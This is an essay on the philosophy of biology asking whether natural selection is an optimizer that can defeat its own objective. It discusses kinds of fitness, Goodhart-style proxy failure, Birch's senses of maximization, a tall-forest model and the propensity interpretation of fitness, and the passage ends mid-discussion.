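# Is natural selection an optimizer that works against its own objective?

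## What are natural selection, fitness and an optimizer?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea together in 1858, and Darwin developed it at length the following year in *On the Origin of Species*. In one of his examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more cubs, the cubs inherit the long legs, and after enough generations most wolves have them. The same process, acting on many traits over many generations, can account for structures as intricate as the eye.

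Biologists and philosophers often describe natural selection as maximizing something, usually "fitness", because its results look designed. Some of its results fit that description badly. Selection can drive a viable population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Some genes spread while harming the organisms that carry them, and many animals, including humans, put effort into things other than leaving descendants. Selection may be an optimizer that sometimes works against its own objective, or it may never have had an objective, in which case the word "optimizer" is misleading. Deciding between these requires clear definitions of "natural selection", "fitness" and "optimizer".

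### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of what natural selection requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents his 1970 and 1978 versions together. Members of a population must differ in body or behaviour, offspring must tend to resemble their parents in these traits, and individuals with different traits must leave different numbers of offspring.

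The wolves meet all three conditions, and removing any one of them stops natural selection. If all wolves had legs of the same length, there would be nothing to select. If leg length depended only on how well a cub ate, the success of fast wolves would not change leg length in the next generation. If long-legged and short-legged wolves left equally many cubs on average, their proportions would change only by chance, which biologists call drift.

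Philosophers have shown that Lewontin's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Peter Godfrey-Smith described two types that leave the same number of offspring, but one breeds twice as fast and takes over. Samir Okasha pointed out that a population can meet the conditions and still not change, because the parents with many offspring may be the ones whose offspring do not resemble them.

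Selection can also keep a population from changing. Darwin studied plants in which each individual bears one of two forms of flower, and he explained why both forms persist by the advantage of crossing between them. Whether a population changes is therefore a poor test of whether selection is acting on it.

"Natural selection" can mean the whole cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance, or, more narrowly, only the difference that traits make to reproduction. Mathematical models that use the narrow sense treat mutation and inheritance as separate terms. Anyone who claims that selection increases some quantity needs to say which sense they mean, because selection in the narrow sense may increase it while mutation decreases it.

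### Kinds of fitness

In evolutionary theory, the fitness of a type is its expected contribution to later generations, whereas in ordinary speech fitness means health or strength. Because bad luck doesn't change the expected contribution, a fast wolf killed by lightning was no less fit than its slower sister.

Several measures are called fitness, and a hypothetical field of 100 annual plants shows how they differ. Fifty plants are tall and 50 are short, and each produces offspring of its own type and then dies. A tall plant leaves on average 3 offspring that grow up, and a short plant leaves 2. Those numbers are the *absolute fitnesses* of the two types. The *mean fitness* of the population is the average over all its members, here 2.5. *Relative fitness* compares a type with the rest of the population. One common way to compute it is to divide absolute fitness by mean fitness, which gives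 1.2 for the tall plants and 0.8 for the short ones.

Relative fitness determines how the proportions change, according to a simple rule:

new share of a type = old share × (absolute fitness of the type ÷ mean fitness)

The tall plants' share of the field rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 1.2, or 60 per cent. There are now 150 tall plants and 100 short ones, and mean fitness has risen to 2.6 because a larger share of the plants are of the fitter type.

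Now suppose that tall plants cast shade, and that once they fill 60 per cent of the field, the shade halves every plant's offspring. Absolute fitness drops to 1.5 for tall plants and 1 for short ones, and mean fitness drops to 1.3. Relative fitness is the same as it would be without the shade, because halving every number leaves the ratios unchanged. Tall plants therefore rise to 69 per cent of the field in either case. Selection between the types depends on relative fitness, while the growth or decline of the whole population depends on absolute fitness, and the two need not change together.

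To account for such changes in the environment, theorists often use *invasion fitness*. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) defines it as the long-term growth rate of a rare type in the environment that the established population has created. If a few tall plants arrive in a field of short ones and their numbers tend to grow, their invasion fitness is positive.

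All of these measures count an organism's own offspring. In 1964 William Hamilton extended the idea to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. An individual's *inclusive fitness* is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness. Relatedness (r) is roughly the probability that a gene picked at random from one individual is also present in the other through common descent. Hamilton's rule then gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative:

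r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper, both measured in reproduction. The biologist George C. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, describes a daughter who can certainly save her father's life by risking her own. Her relatedness to him is one half, so if both have the same prospects of future reproduction, selection favours taking the risk as long as her chance of dying is below one half. For a nephew, with a relatedness of one quarter, the limit is one quarter.

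Field studies support the general pattern. Williams cites work on ground squirrels and related rodents, in which the animals most likely to have close kin nearby give most of the alarm calls, and are more likely to call when such kin are actually present. A squirrel can do this without knowing any coefficients of relatedness, by responding to cues that went along with kinship in the past. Reproductive prospects matter as well as kinship. A mother and her adolescent daughter are equally related to each other, but help to the daughter does more for later generations because she has her reproductive life ahead of her.

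### When advantage depends on numbers

In the shaded field, tall plants always left one and a half times as many offspring as short ones, but often a type's advantage depends on how common the types are. Selection is then called *frequency-dependent*. If each of two types has the advantage when it is rare, the rarer type spreads and the population settles at a mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example, reported by Michio Hori in 1993, of an African lake fish that feeds by tearing scales off other fish. Some individuals have mouths that twist to the right and others to the left, so they attack from opposite sides. Prey learn to guard the side from which most attacks come, so the rarer form feeds more easily.

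Textbooks differ on what counts as frequency-dependent selection. Some call selection frequency-dependent whenever a type's fitness varies with the make-up of the population, and the shaded field meets that definition. Parvinen and Dieckmann call selection frequency-independent if the ratio of the types' fitnesses is the same in every environment the population can produce. By that definition, selection in the shaded field is frequency-independent, even though everything in it is doing worse. This stricter definition is more useful here because it separates a change in which type has the advantage from a change in how well the whole population is doing.

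### Two senses of "optimizer"

In the wider sense, an optimizer is a process or system that reliably moves things towards higher values of some quantity, whether or not anything in it represents that quantity. A ball rolling into a valley reliably lowers its potential energy without containing a plan of the valley. In the narrower sense, an optimizer contains a representation of a goal and searches for ways to reach it. Examples include a chess program that generates possible moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move, and a person comparing routes on a map.

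Natural selection could be an optimizer only in the wider sense. Darwin introduced it by comparison with breeders, who choose which dogs or pigeons will mate and know what kind of animal they want. In nature, organisms vary and some leave more descendants than others, but nothing compares possible future populations and picks one, and no part of the process represents fitness. If selection has an objective at all, it is one that observers attribute to it because of what it tends to increase.

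Biologists often make such attributions. In 1932 Sewall Wright compared adaptive evolution to climbing hills on a landscape whose height is fitness. Researchers also build optimality models, which assume that selection alone has shaped a trait and predict the form that would maximize individual fitness within stated limits. Typically, they use these models to predict things like how a mother should divide her resources between sons and daughters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes the belief that selection has made most traits locally optimal from the view that looking for good design is an efficient way to study traits. A biologist can hold the second view and reject the first, so the success of optimality models as a research method does not show that selection is an optimizer.

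Selection is also called "optimizing" in a technical sense when it maximizes some measure of fitness. Parvinen and Dieckmann use the word this way, and by their criteria only some frequency-dependent selection is optimizing. Whether selection is an optimizer in this wider sense may therefore differ from case to case.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that when people reward or select on a measure that used to track a goal, the measure tends to stop tracking it.

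### From Darwin to Williams

People have suspected that selection can do damage for nearly as long as population genetics has existed. Darwin seems at first to rule this out, writing in the *Origin* that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Parvinen and Dieckmann quote the line as an example of a "Panglossian" view, named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

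Darwin was more careful in the lines around that sentence, which Darwin Online prints with the variants of all six editions. He was attacking the idea that the rattlesnake has a rattle in order to warn its prey. He accepted that a part may both help and harm its owner, as long as it does more good than harm. In 1872 he moved that qualification into the sentence itself, which then ruled out "any structure more injurious than beneficial to that being". He also thought that selection makes a species only about as perfect as its local competitors, and gave as an example the native plants and animals of New Zealand, which were then giving way to European arrivals.

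Darwin did not settle whose good he meant. A few lines later he says that a being whose injurious part is not modified "will become extinct", and only a species can go extinct. He uses "being" for both the individual and its species, as if their interests were the same.

In *The Causes of Evolution*, J. B. S. Haldane (1932) called it a fallacy, latent in most Darwinian arguments, that selection always makes an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. The claim holds for a rare and scattered species, whose members mostly contend with climate and other species. In a dense species, members compete with one another, and a trait that helps its owner win can prove "ultimately disastrous for the species". Haldane suggested that the weight of their own horns and spines had driven some animals extinct, but he admitted that such cases were "all somewhat uncertain" and turned to pollen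 for firmer data.

Far more pollen grains usually land on a flower than it has ovules to fertilize, so the grains compete. In one evening primrose cross, a plant that made two genetic types of pollen in equal numbers produced 254 offspring from one type and 93 from the other, because the second grew its pollen tubes more slowly. Haldane concluded that a gene for fast pollen tubes would spread even if it did moderate harm to the adult plant. The counts show that the pollen competes, but the harm to the adult was an inference, though a sound one in principle. Haldane did not think that competition rewards only selfishness, and in the same chapter he treats altruism towards descendants and near relations as "a kind of Darwinian fitness", a generation before Hamilton.

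Ten years later, in *Evolution*, Julian Huxley (1942) followed Haldane in suggesting that selection arising from competition within a species is "on the whole a biological evil". His examples include the peacock's train, the bulk of male sea-elephants, the overproduction of pollen in wind-pollinated plants, and the *Kallima* butterfly, which resembles a dead leaf far more closely than could help the species as a whole. Huxley expected selection on such traits to stop at a balance where the advantages to the individual slightly outweigh the disadvantages. In his account, this leaves the species vulnerable to extinction if conditions change too fast.

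Huxley aimed the argument at militarists and laissez-faire economists who thought ruthless competition would bring progress. He called selection "blind and mechanical" and thought it could ensure only survival. Yet two parts later, the book defends evolutionary progress as a real but exceptional result of evolution. He was pessimistic about one kind of selection, but gave selection between groups much credit for social life.

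Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, only partly belongs in this line. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Konrad Lorenz*, he blames selection within the human species in prehistoric times for a level of aggression that does harm today. He put this forward as a belief for psychologists to test. He was optimistic about evolution as a whole, and Lorenz (1963), in *On Aggression*, sees in it "a general trend to the higher" and an increase in value at nearly every step. Lorenz (1973), in *Man's Race Against Himself*, complains that commercial competition between people destroys what the forces of nature have created.

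Williams, writing in 1988, was the harshest of them. He was responding to Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather, who had argued in an 1893 lecture that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" of evolution, and had charged nature with moral indifference. Williams thought that charge too mild. He described natural selection as "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness", where selfishness meant the replication of an organism's own genes. He called nature grossly immoral in the sense in which a pacifist calls war immoral, meaning that it systematically produces repugnant results, whether or not anybody intends them.

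Williams listed Julian Huxley's later commentary on the lecture among those "better left unsaid". Haldane and Julian Huxley held that selection often fails to serve the species, whereas Williams held that it is very good at spreading genes and that spreading genes is bad.

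## Can natural selection have an objective, and what would it be?

Anyone who says that natural selection works against its own objective has to show that some standard, such as the good of the species or the spread of genes, belongs to selection itself and not only to the person judging it. Selection has no intentions, so philosophers have looked for other grounds for attributing an objective to it.

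### Reasons that nobody has in mind

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was the most willing to treat natural selection as if it had reasons, an approach he defended in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and other works. One of his examples is the newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of its foster parents' nest. There is a good reason to do this, because the foster parents then bring all their food to the cuckoo, but the chick does not know the reason, and neither did its ancestors. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" and thought they were real enough to be useful in science. Chicks that cleared the nest left more descendants because of the extra food, and a biologist who knows this can predict that chicks will not clear the nest where they lose little by sharing.

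The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Dennett among the "explanatory" adaptationists, who hold that the apparent design of organisms is the main thing evolutionary theory has to explain. But his argument doesn't establish an objective for selection as a whole, because the reasons he identifies belong to particular features of particular organisms, and they conflict. For example, there is a reason why a cuckoo chick shoves its host's eggs out of the nest, and also a reason why host birds throw out odd-looking eggs.

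Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, made this distinction explicit in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists constantly describe evolved things as agents with goals and strategies, which Okasha calls agential thinking. According to Robert Wilson's review, also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks this habit is often justified for the products of selection, such as ants and cacti, but often confusing when biologists apply it to selection itself.

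The philosopher Jonathan Birch's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, opens with a case in which it is hard to resist attributing a goal. At the end of each day, some workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* seal their nest entrance from the outside. They die in the cold, but their sisters are safer. According to Okasha, three kinds of fact can justify saying that the workers do this to protect the nest. Their behaviour may reach the same end from different starting points, it may adjust to circumstances, and it may be an adaptation, meaning a trait that evolved because of the advantage it gave. Okasha adds a condition called unity of purpose, which requires that the organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal.

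Natural selection does badly on these tests. As Birch reports, Okasha concludes that it is not an agent, is not goal-directed and does not reliably maximize any quantity except under restrictive assumptions. Even a process that reliably maximized something might not have a goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who took the body's regulation of water in the blood as a model of goal-directedness. The body brings the level back to about 90 per cent from above or below, and adjusts internally when something disturbs it. Nagel added a further requirement to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because simple physical law takes it there. A process could therefore be an optimizer in the wider sense, as a rolling ball is, and still have no goal by Nagel's standard.

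Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting motives and still count as agents, so a plant might too, even though some of its genes work against the rest. This is a fair point about plants, but it does little to show that selection has a unified purpose, because selection favours both cuckoos that are better at pushing host eggs out of the nest and hosts that are better at defending against cuckoos.

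Some biologists go further than Okasha and argue that the purposes of organisms direct evolution. Jerry Coyne rejects this in *A new paper attacking the idea of purpose agency and goals* (2025), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He points out that cats grow longer fur in cold seasons because selection favoured genes that produce more fur when the body detects cold. On this view, selection produces goal-directed organisms, but their existence is not evidence that selection itself has a goal.

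### Selection of and selection for

Even if selection as a whole has no goal, there may still be a fact about what it favours in a given case. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober explained this with a toy. Balls of several sizes sit in a closed cylinder with shelves across it, and the holes in the shelves get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness. Painting the green balls red would not change where they end up, but making them larger would.

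The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection can support this distinction. Their argument starts from traits that always occur together. A frog snaps at flies, and it also snaps at small dark moving dots, because in its pond the dots are flies. A breeder could select frogs for one of these habits by intending to, but natural selection has no intentions. General laws about which traits win could also distinguish the two habits, but they saw no prospect of such laws because which trait wins depends so heavily on circumstances. They concluded that the theory provides no fact about which of two linked traits selection was for.

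Sober and the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied that the difference is causal and needs no mind to draw it. Size, not colour, can determine which balls get through a hole without anyone intending it. Similarly, flies nourish frogs, while dots as such do not. In *What Darwin Got Wrong: summary of replies to our critics*, published by Science in the net, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that general explanations by natural selection rest on correlations between a trait and reproductive success. But they accepted that a detailed study of one trait in one species can sometimes reveal causes. That concession largely supports the critics, because if research can find the cause in a particular case, the cause exists whether or not a general law covers it.

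Sober's distinction identifies the traits that make a difference, but not a final objective, because a useful trait has a long chain of effects. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experimenters can show with lamps that the plankton follow the light, but the advantage is probably that this keeps them away from predators. He notes that picking one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Similarly, a tall trunk brings a tree more light, which lets it make more seeds, which carry more copies of the genes for tall trunks. The causal facts do not determine which of these effects is the objective.

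### Can selection fail by its own standard?

Goodhart's law suggests one way selection might defeat itself, by rewarding a stand-in for its supposed objective. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the law under the name "proxy failure". In its scheme, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. Its opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government wanted fewer rats and paid for rat tails. Residents began to breed rats for their tails, and tailless rats appeared in the streets. The scheme does not require awareness, so a population of peahens can be the regulator, with mating as the reward.

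Tuomas Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects that natural selection cannot fail in this way. A failure is a mismatch between an actual result and a desired one, so whether something counts as a failure depends on whose desires are considered. Addiction is a failure for a person with long-term plans, even though the brain's dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu allows that such conflicts can occur at every level of life, wherever one adaptive system acts to control another that adjusts in response. But natural selection sets the terms on which these systems compete rather than competing itself, so there is no further standard it could fail to meet.

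John and colleagues replied that success and failure always depend on the choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no choice is the correct one. They also doubted what they took to be Pernu's suggestion that the wider system should always set the standard. A market can increase its total profits by getting people addicted to a product, and then the individuals' goals arguably ought to come first.

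Pernu is right about anyone who defines the objective of selection as whatever selection favours. Selection cannot fail to meet an objective defined that way, but calling it an optimizer then tells us nothing, since every process "optimizes" its own results in that sense. The claim that selection works against its own objective is meaningful only if someone names the objective in advance and selection could fail to meet it. There are four common candidates.

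### Four candidates

*Population mean fitness* is the measure of height in the modern textbook version of Wright's picture of evolution as hill-climbing. It comes closest to what people usually mean when they say a population is doing well.

Biologists who study behaviour usually choose an organism's inclusive fitness as the objective. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximize this quantity, and then check whether it does that. The theorist Alan Grafen calls this the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy. It does not require the animal to calculate anything.

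*The spread of gene copies* is the candidate that Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The word "gene" can mean a particular stretch of DNA in a particular cell, which Birch calls a gene-token, or an inherited type, such as the version of a gene that makes pea flowers white. Biologists call alternative versions of a gene *alleles*, and the place in the genome that they can occupy a *locus*. The molecules in a pea plant perish when the plant does, but the type can last and become more common through copies made of new material.

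An allele spreads when its share of the places at its locus rises across the population, at the expense of the other alleles. This is different from an increase in the amount of DNA. An onion cell holds about five times as much DNA as a human cell, but that doesn't mean onions have been more successful. An elephant's body contains far more copies of each of its genes than a mouse's does, but nearly all of those copies die with the elephant. Okasha therefore describes a gene's goal as outcompeting its alleles. Birch considers this much more fictional than saying that an ant has a goal, because ants do something like choosing and genes do not. He still finds the fiction useful because it makes a complicated change in a population easy to picture.

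What benefits a gene usually benefits the organism carrying it, but there are exceptions even when no gene harms its carrier in any obvious way. Birch describes an example from the economist Arthur Robson. One allele makes its carriers take a gamble that produces 9 offspring each in a good year and 1 each in a bad year. A rival allele gives each carrier a separate, equal chance of 8 offspring or 1. If good and bad years are equally likely, the first gamble gives an individual more offspring on average, 5 against 4.5. But over one good year and one bad year, carriers of the first allele multiply by 9 × 1 = 9. Carriers of the second multiply by about 4.5 each year, because individual luck averages out across a large group, and 4.5 × 4.5 is about 20. The second allele takes over, although each of its carriers could expect more offspring from the other gamble.

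*The persistence of a group or species* is the objective implied by Haldane's worry about horns and spines. Okasha is sceptical of treating groups as if they had goals, because competition among members usually undermines any common purpose. He makes an exception for groups that suppress this competition, such as the human body, which is a group of cells, and perhaps the most tightly organized insect colonies.

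People sometimes try to avoid choosing between these candidates by looking at what evolution has produced most of, which depends on how they weight organisms. If every individual counts equally, microbes rank first, among them the ocean bacteria of the *Pelagibacter* group, with roughly 10²⁸ cells. By mass, plants rank first, especially trees. By energy captured, plants and algae together rank first, and animals rank low because most of the energy is lost at each step up the food chain. Humans rank first if organisms are weighted by the energy they control outside their bodies, such as fuel and electricity.

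The theory of natural selection gives no reason to prefer one of these weightings over the others. This is a good argument against inferring an objective from the present state of life on Earth. It is a weaker argument against taking the spread of genes, as defined above, to be the objective. An allele's share at a locus is measured against other alleles in the same population, so a pine allele does not compete with bacterial alleles for share.

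### Birch's four senses of maximization

The claim that selection maximizes a quantity can mean several things, even when the quantity is specified. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch separates four claims that biologists often conflate. They differ in whether they concern the population average or individuals' traits, and in whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
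|---|---|---|
| Population mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness (or inclusive fitness) | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the best feasible trait | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

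An "equilibrium" here is a state in which gene frequencies no longer change. Defenders of MAX-B often cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, while Grafen's Formal Darwinism project concerns the two individual versions.

Birch argues that none of the four claims entails any of the others. Claims about where a population stops evolving do not establish which direction it evolves in. A population might stay at every fitness peak it reached, yet have no tendency to climb towards one. It might also climb whenever it evolved, but stop partway up.

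Sickle-cell anaemia makes the gap between the population and the individual easier to see. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist it, people with two copies have severe anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. If their relative chances of surviving to have children were 1, 0 and 0.8 (invented numbers) and people mated at random, the allele would settle at one sixth of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness would then be about 0.83, the highest that any mixture of the two alleles can produce, so the population would meet the standard of MAX-A. But only 28 per cent of newborns would have the resistant combination, and the rest would have a worse trait than they might have had, so MAX-C would be false of this population.

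Defenders of MAX-C can answer that the mixture is only temporary. A mutation that gave resistance without the anaemia would spread, and one may eventually arise. Birch accepts this as a reading of MAX-C, but it makes MAX-C a claim about the long run that depends on the right mutations occurring.

In the reverse case, familiar from game theory, every individual does the best it can and the population does badly. A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which nobody could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Birch notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that mean fitness in such a state is rarely at its maximum and sometimes at its minimum. Forests are a good example.

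### Why trees are tall

A tree uses a lot of wood to hold up its leaves. If all the trees in a forest were half as tall, they would get the same sunlight and could put the saved resources into seeds. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins imagined a forest whose trees had agreed to stay short, and called it the Forest of Friendship. The agreement would not last, because a tree that broke it would grow above its neighbours and get more of the light.

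A small model with invented numbers shows the steps. Each tree shares light with one neighbour, and the pair gets enough for 20 seeds. If they are the same height, each gets enough for 10. If one is taller, it gets enough for 14 and the shorter one gets enough for 6. Growing a tall trunk uses resources that could have made 3 seeds.

| | Short neighbour | Tall neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds of a short tree | 10 | 6 |
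| Seeds of a tall tree | 11 | 7 |

A tall tree makes one more seed than a short tree would in its place, whether its neighbour is tall or short. If trees breed true for height, neighbours are unrelated and all seeds have the same chance of growing up, a tall type that starts at 1 per cent of the forest reaches 99 per cent in about 80 generations. As it spreads, mean seed output per tree falls steadily. The mean is 10 − 3p, where p is the share of tall trees, so it is 10 seeds in an all-short forest and 7 in an all-tall one.

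The outcome is a failure if we measure it by population mean fitness, counted in seeds. Selection alone, without mutation or bad luck, has cut the average by 30 per cent, to the lowest value the model allows. Both MAX-A and MAX-B are false here. The verdict changes if fitness means offspring that grow into adult trees. The forest is always full, so the lost seeds would have had no room to grow. Each tree is replaced on average by one other, so mean fitness is 1 in both the short forest and the tall one.

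Measured by inclusive fitness, the outcome is a success. When neighbours are unrelated, a tree's inclusive fitness is just its own reproduction, and in the tall forest any tree that stayed short would make 6 seeds instead of 7. Each tree is therefore doing as well as it can given its neighbours. MAX-C allows for this conditional kind of maximizing, and MAX-D also holds in this model because the population moved steadily towards this outcome.

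The spread of gene copies cannot be selection's objective for genes in general, because at any one locus an allele can gain share only if another allele loses it. The allele for tall trunks, for example, has gone from very rare to nearly universal by displacing the allele for short trunks. This is the clearest success of all if the objective is to spread the tall-trunk allele, but a failure if it is to spread the short-trunk allele.

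Growing taller could help or hurt the persistence of the species. Tall trees make fewer seeds, so they may be slower to recolonize the ground after a fire. But a species that had stayed short would lose to the first taller species whose seeds blew in. The model can't be used to weigh these effects because it includes neither fires nor competing species.

| Candidate objective | Short forest | Tall forest | Verdict |
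|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness, in seeds | 10 | 7 | Failure |
| Mean fitness, in adult successors, if the forest is full | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Inclusive fitness of each tree | Could gain a seed by growing tall | Would lose a seed by staying short | Success |
| Share of the allele for tall trunks | About 0 | About 100 per cent | Success |
| Persistence of the species | Open to taller invaders | Possibly slower to recover from fires | Undecided |

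The facts about the trees are the same in every row. A forester who sells seeds can fairly call the tall forest a failure, and so can a biologist comparing it with a forest on another island where the race for light never began. John and colleagues defend such comparisons because they help explain why some populations thrive and others collapse, though they admit that "the good of the population" is a contentious goal. But to say that selection has defeated *its own* objective, we need a reason to treat the whole forest's seed output as that objective. In this model, which type of tree spreads depends only on the difference between neighbours, not on the forest's total output.

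The candidates sometimes agree. Suppose that neighbouring trees are full siblings that sprouted from the same fruit, and that their own seeds scatter widely. A tree that stays short makes 1 fewer seed, but its neighbour makes 4 more. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours staying short if relatedness times 4 is greater than 1. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the product is 2. The forest stays short, and both each tree's inclusive fitness and the average number of seeds are as high as they can be.

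## Is fitness a goal or a proxy for something else?

The model forest had built-in fitness values. In a real forest, a biologist has to estimate a tree's fitness, which is its expected contribution to later generations, and can use counts of seeds or seedlings as a proxy. Success in one generation can also be a proxy for success over many, and an organism's body can be a proxy for the genes it passes on.

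Goodhart's law applies only where something rewards or selects on the proxy. A biologist's seed count doesn't meet that condition, because it has no effect on which trees spread. The gap between body and genes is a better candidate, because selection acts on bodies but the next generation inherits only the genes.

### Counted offspring and expected offspring

A biologist might say that long-legged wolves became common because they were fitter. If "fitter" just means "left more offspring", this explanation is empty, since it amounts to saying that the wolves that left more offspring left more offspring. In *Optimality Models and the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Roffé and Ginnobili cite versions of this circularity objection from Darwin's Victorian critic St George Mivart, the philosopher Karl Popper, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini.

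The most widely accepted answer is the propensity interpretation of fitness, which Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) introduced. They held that fitness is an ability to survive and reproduce in a given environment. An organism can have an ability without getting to use it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so the fast wolf killed by lightning still counts as fit.

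Each organism has some probability of leaving no offspring, some probability of leaving one, and so on. Brandon calculated fitness by multiplying each possible number of offspring by its probability and adding up the results. A wolf with an equal chance of leaving no cubs or six has a fitness of 3, whichever happens. The number of cubs it actually leaves is only evidence about its fitness, as a run of tosses is evidence about whether a coin is biased.

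The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg objected in 1982 that this is still circular. If the only way to detect a propensity to reproduce is to count offspring, citing it explains no more than Molière's doctors did when they said opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Brandon and Beatty replied that biologists can also detect the propensity by studying how an organism's body works in its surroundings, just as a person can find out that a coin is biased by examining how its weight is distributed, without tossing it. They had in mind the optimality models that ecologists use.

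One of Beatty's examples was C. S. Holling's 1964 study of praying mantises. Holling used the geometry of the mantis's grasping foreleg to calculate how large an insect it could hold securely. He then showed mantises prey of various sizes, and they tried to catch those close to the size he had calculated.

Roffé and Ginnobili point out that a model like Holling's yields an amount of energy, not a fitness value. Energy converts directly into fitness only if each extra unit adds the same amount of fitness, and there is no general reason to expect that, since a mantis that eats twice as much need not leave twice as many young. Roffé and Ginnobili think it is more promising to use such models to help show which of two types is fitter, but not by how much. That would be enough to avoid circularity wherever somebody has done the engineering analysis, though anyone who needs numbers will usually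 still have to count offspring.

Sober raises a separate difficulty in *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*. Two traits that always occur together must have the same fitness, even if one helps its owners survive and the other does nothing or harms them. In his toy cylinder, being green and being small carry the same chance of reaching the bottom, though only size affects that chance. A trait's fitness is therefore a poor measure of what the trait itself contributes.

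### Fitness as a statistical summary

Some philosophers conclude that fitness does not cause anything. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, separate "vernacular" fitness, the overall competitive advantage an organism gets from its traits, from "predictive" fitness, the expected rate of increase used in the equations of population genetics. They argue that predictive fitness does not cause a population to change, just as the expected return on an investment does not cause the investment to grow.

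Matthen and Ariew criticize Sober's comparison of selection to a Newtonian force, which acts on a population alongside other forces such as mutation and drift. Physicists can add gravity to electrical attraction because they measure both in the same units. Matthen and Ariew imagine a species that cares for its young, resists malaria, and is weak but quick. Nobody has a formula for combining the effects of these traits, so biologists estimate overall fitness from the numbers of offspring.

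They also deny that drift is a separate force. Four tosses of a fair coin are six times as likely to give two heads as four heads, but the same coin and the same way of tossing explain both results. Similarly, the less fit of two types can take over a population without any extra cause.

On this view, selection is a statistical trend, like the flow of heat through a pan of water, which results from many collisions between molecules. Matthen and Ariew illustrate this with savings split equally between a fund that grows by 6 per cent a year and one that grows by 2 per cent. Overall growth rises from 4 per cent in the first year to about 5.3 per cent after 40 years, just as mean fitness rose in the field of tall and short plants. Neither fund's growth rate changes, and the average rises only because the faster-growing fund makes up a larger share of the savings each year.

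Defenders of the statistical view have also argued that the line between selection and drift depends on the observer. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) describe two types in an environment where warm and cold years are equally likely. One type leaves 6 offspring in a warm year and 4 in a cold one, and the other does the reverse. Walsh and his colleagues suggest that the resulting change could count as selection, because one type does better each year, or as drift, because neither has an advantage in the long run.

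The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the standard equations for the frequencies of types leave no such choice. If the two types start out equally common, a single warm year takes the first to 60 per cent of the population, whereas drift in a large population would leave it close to half. The Price equation, a general formula that splits the change in a population's average trait into parts, allows more freedom, because a researcher can treat the weather either as part of what was expected or as a departure from it. The example therefore shows that one way of dividing up the change is flexible, which is less than Walsh and colleagues wanted to show.

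The dispute is partly about the word "cause". Matthen and Ariew accept that there are statistical causes at the level of populations, and that good eyesight can keep an animal from falling off a cliff. They deny only that selection is a physical process in which each stage produces the next. This matters less than one might expect to whether fitness is selection's objective, because selection doesn't pursue fitness if fitness is a summary of births and deaths, and if fitness is an ability, it belongs to organisms rather than to the process that sorts them.

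### One generation and many

Brandon's formula covers only the next generation, which is a problem. *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Pence and Ramsey, 2013) discusses three kinds of counterexample. For example, some fruit flies carry a "grandchildless" mutation, which doesn't change how many offspring they have but makes all of those offspring sterile. Counting grandchildren would solve that case, but some mutations in other species cause sterility only after dozens of generations.

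The age at which an animal breeds matters too. If two animals each have two offspring, one at age 5 and the other at age 10, and their young inherit their parent's breeding age, the early breeder has four grandchildren by the time the late breeder has two children. The third problem is that variation in the number of offspring can reverse the ranking of two types.

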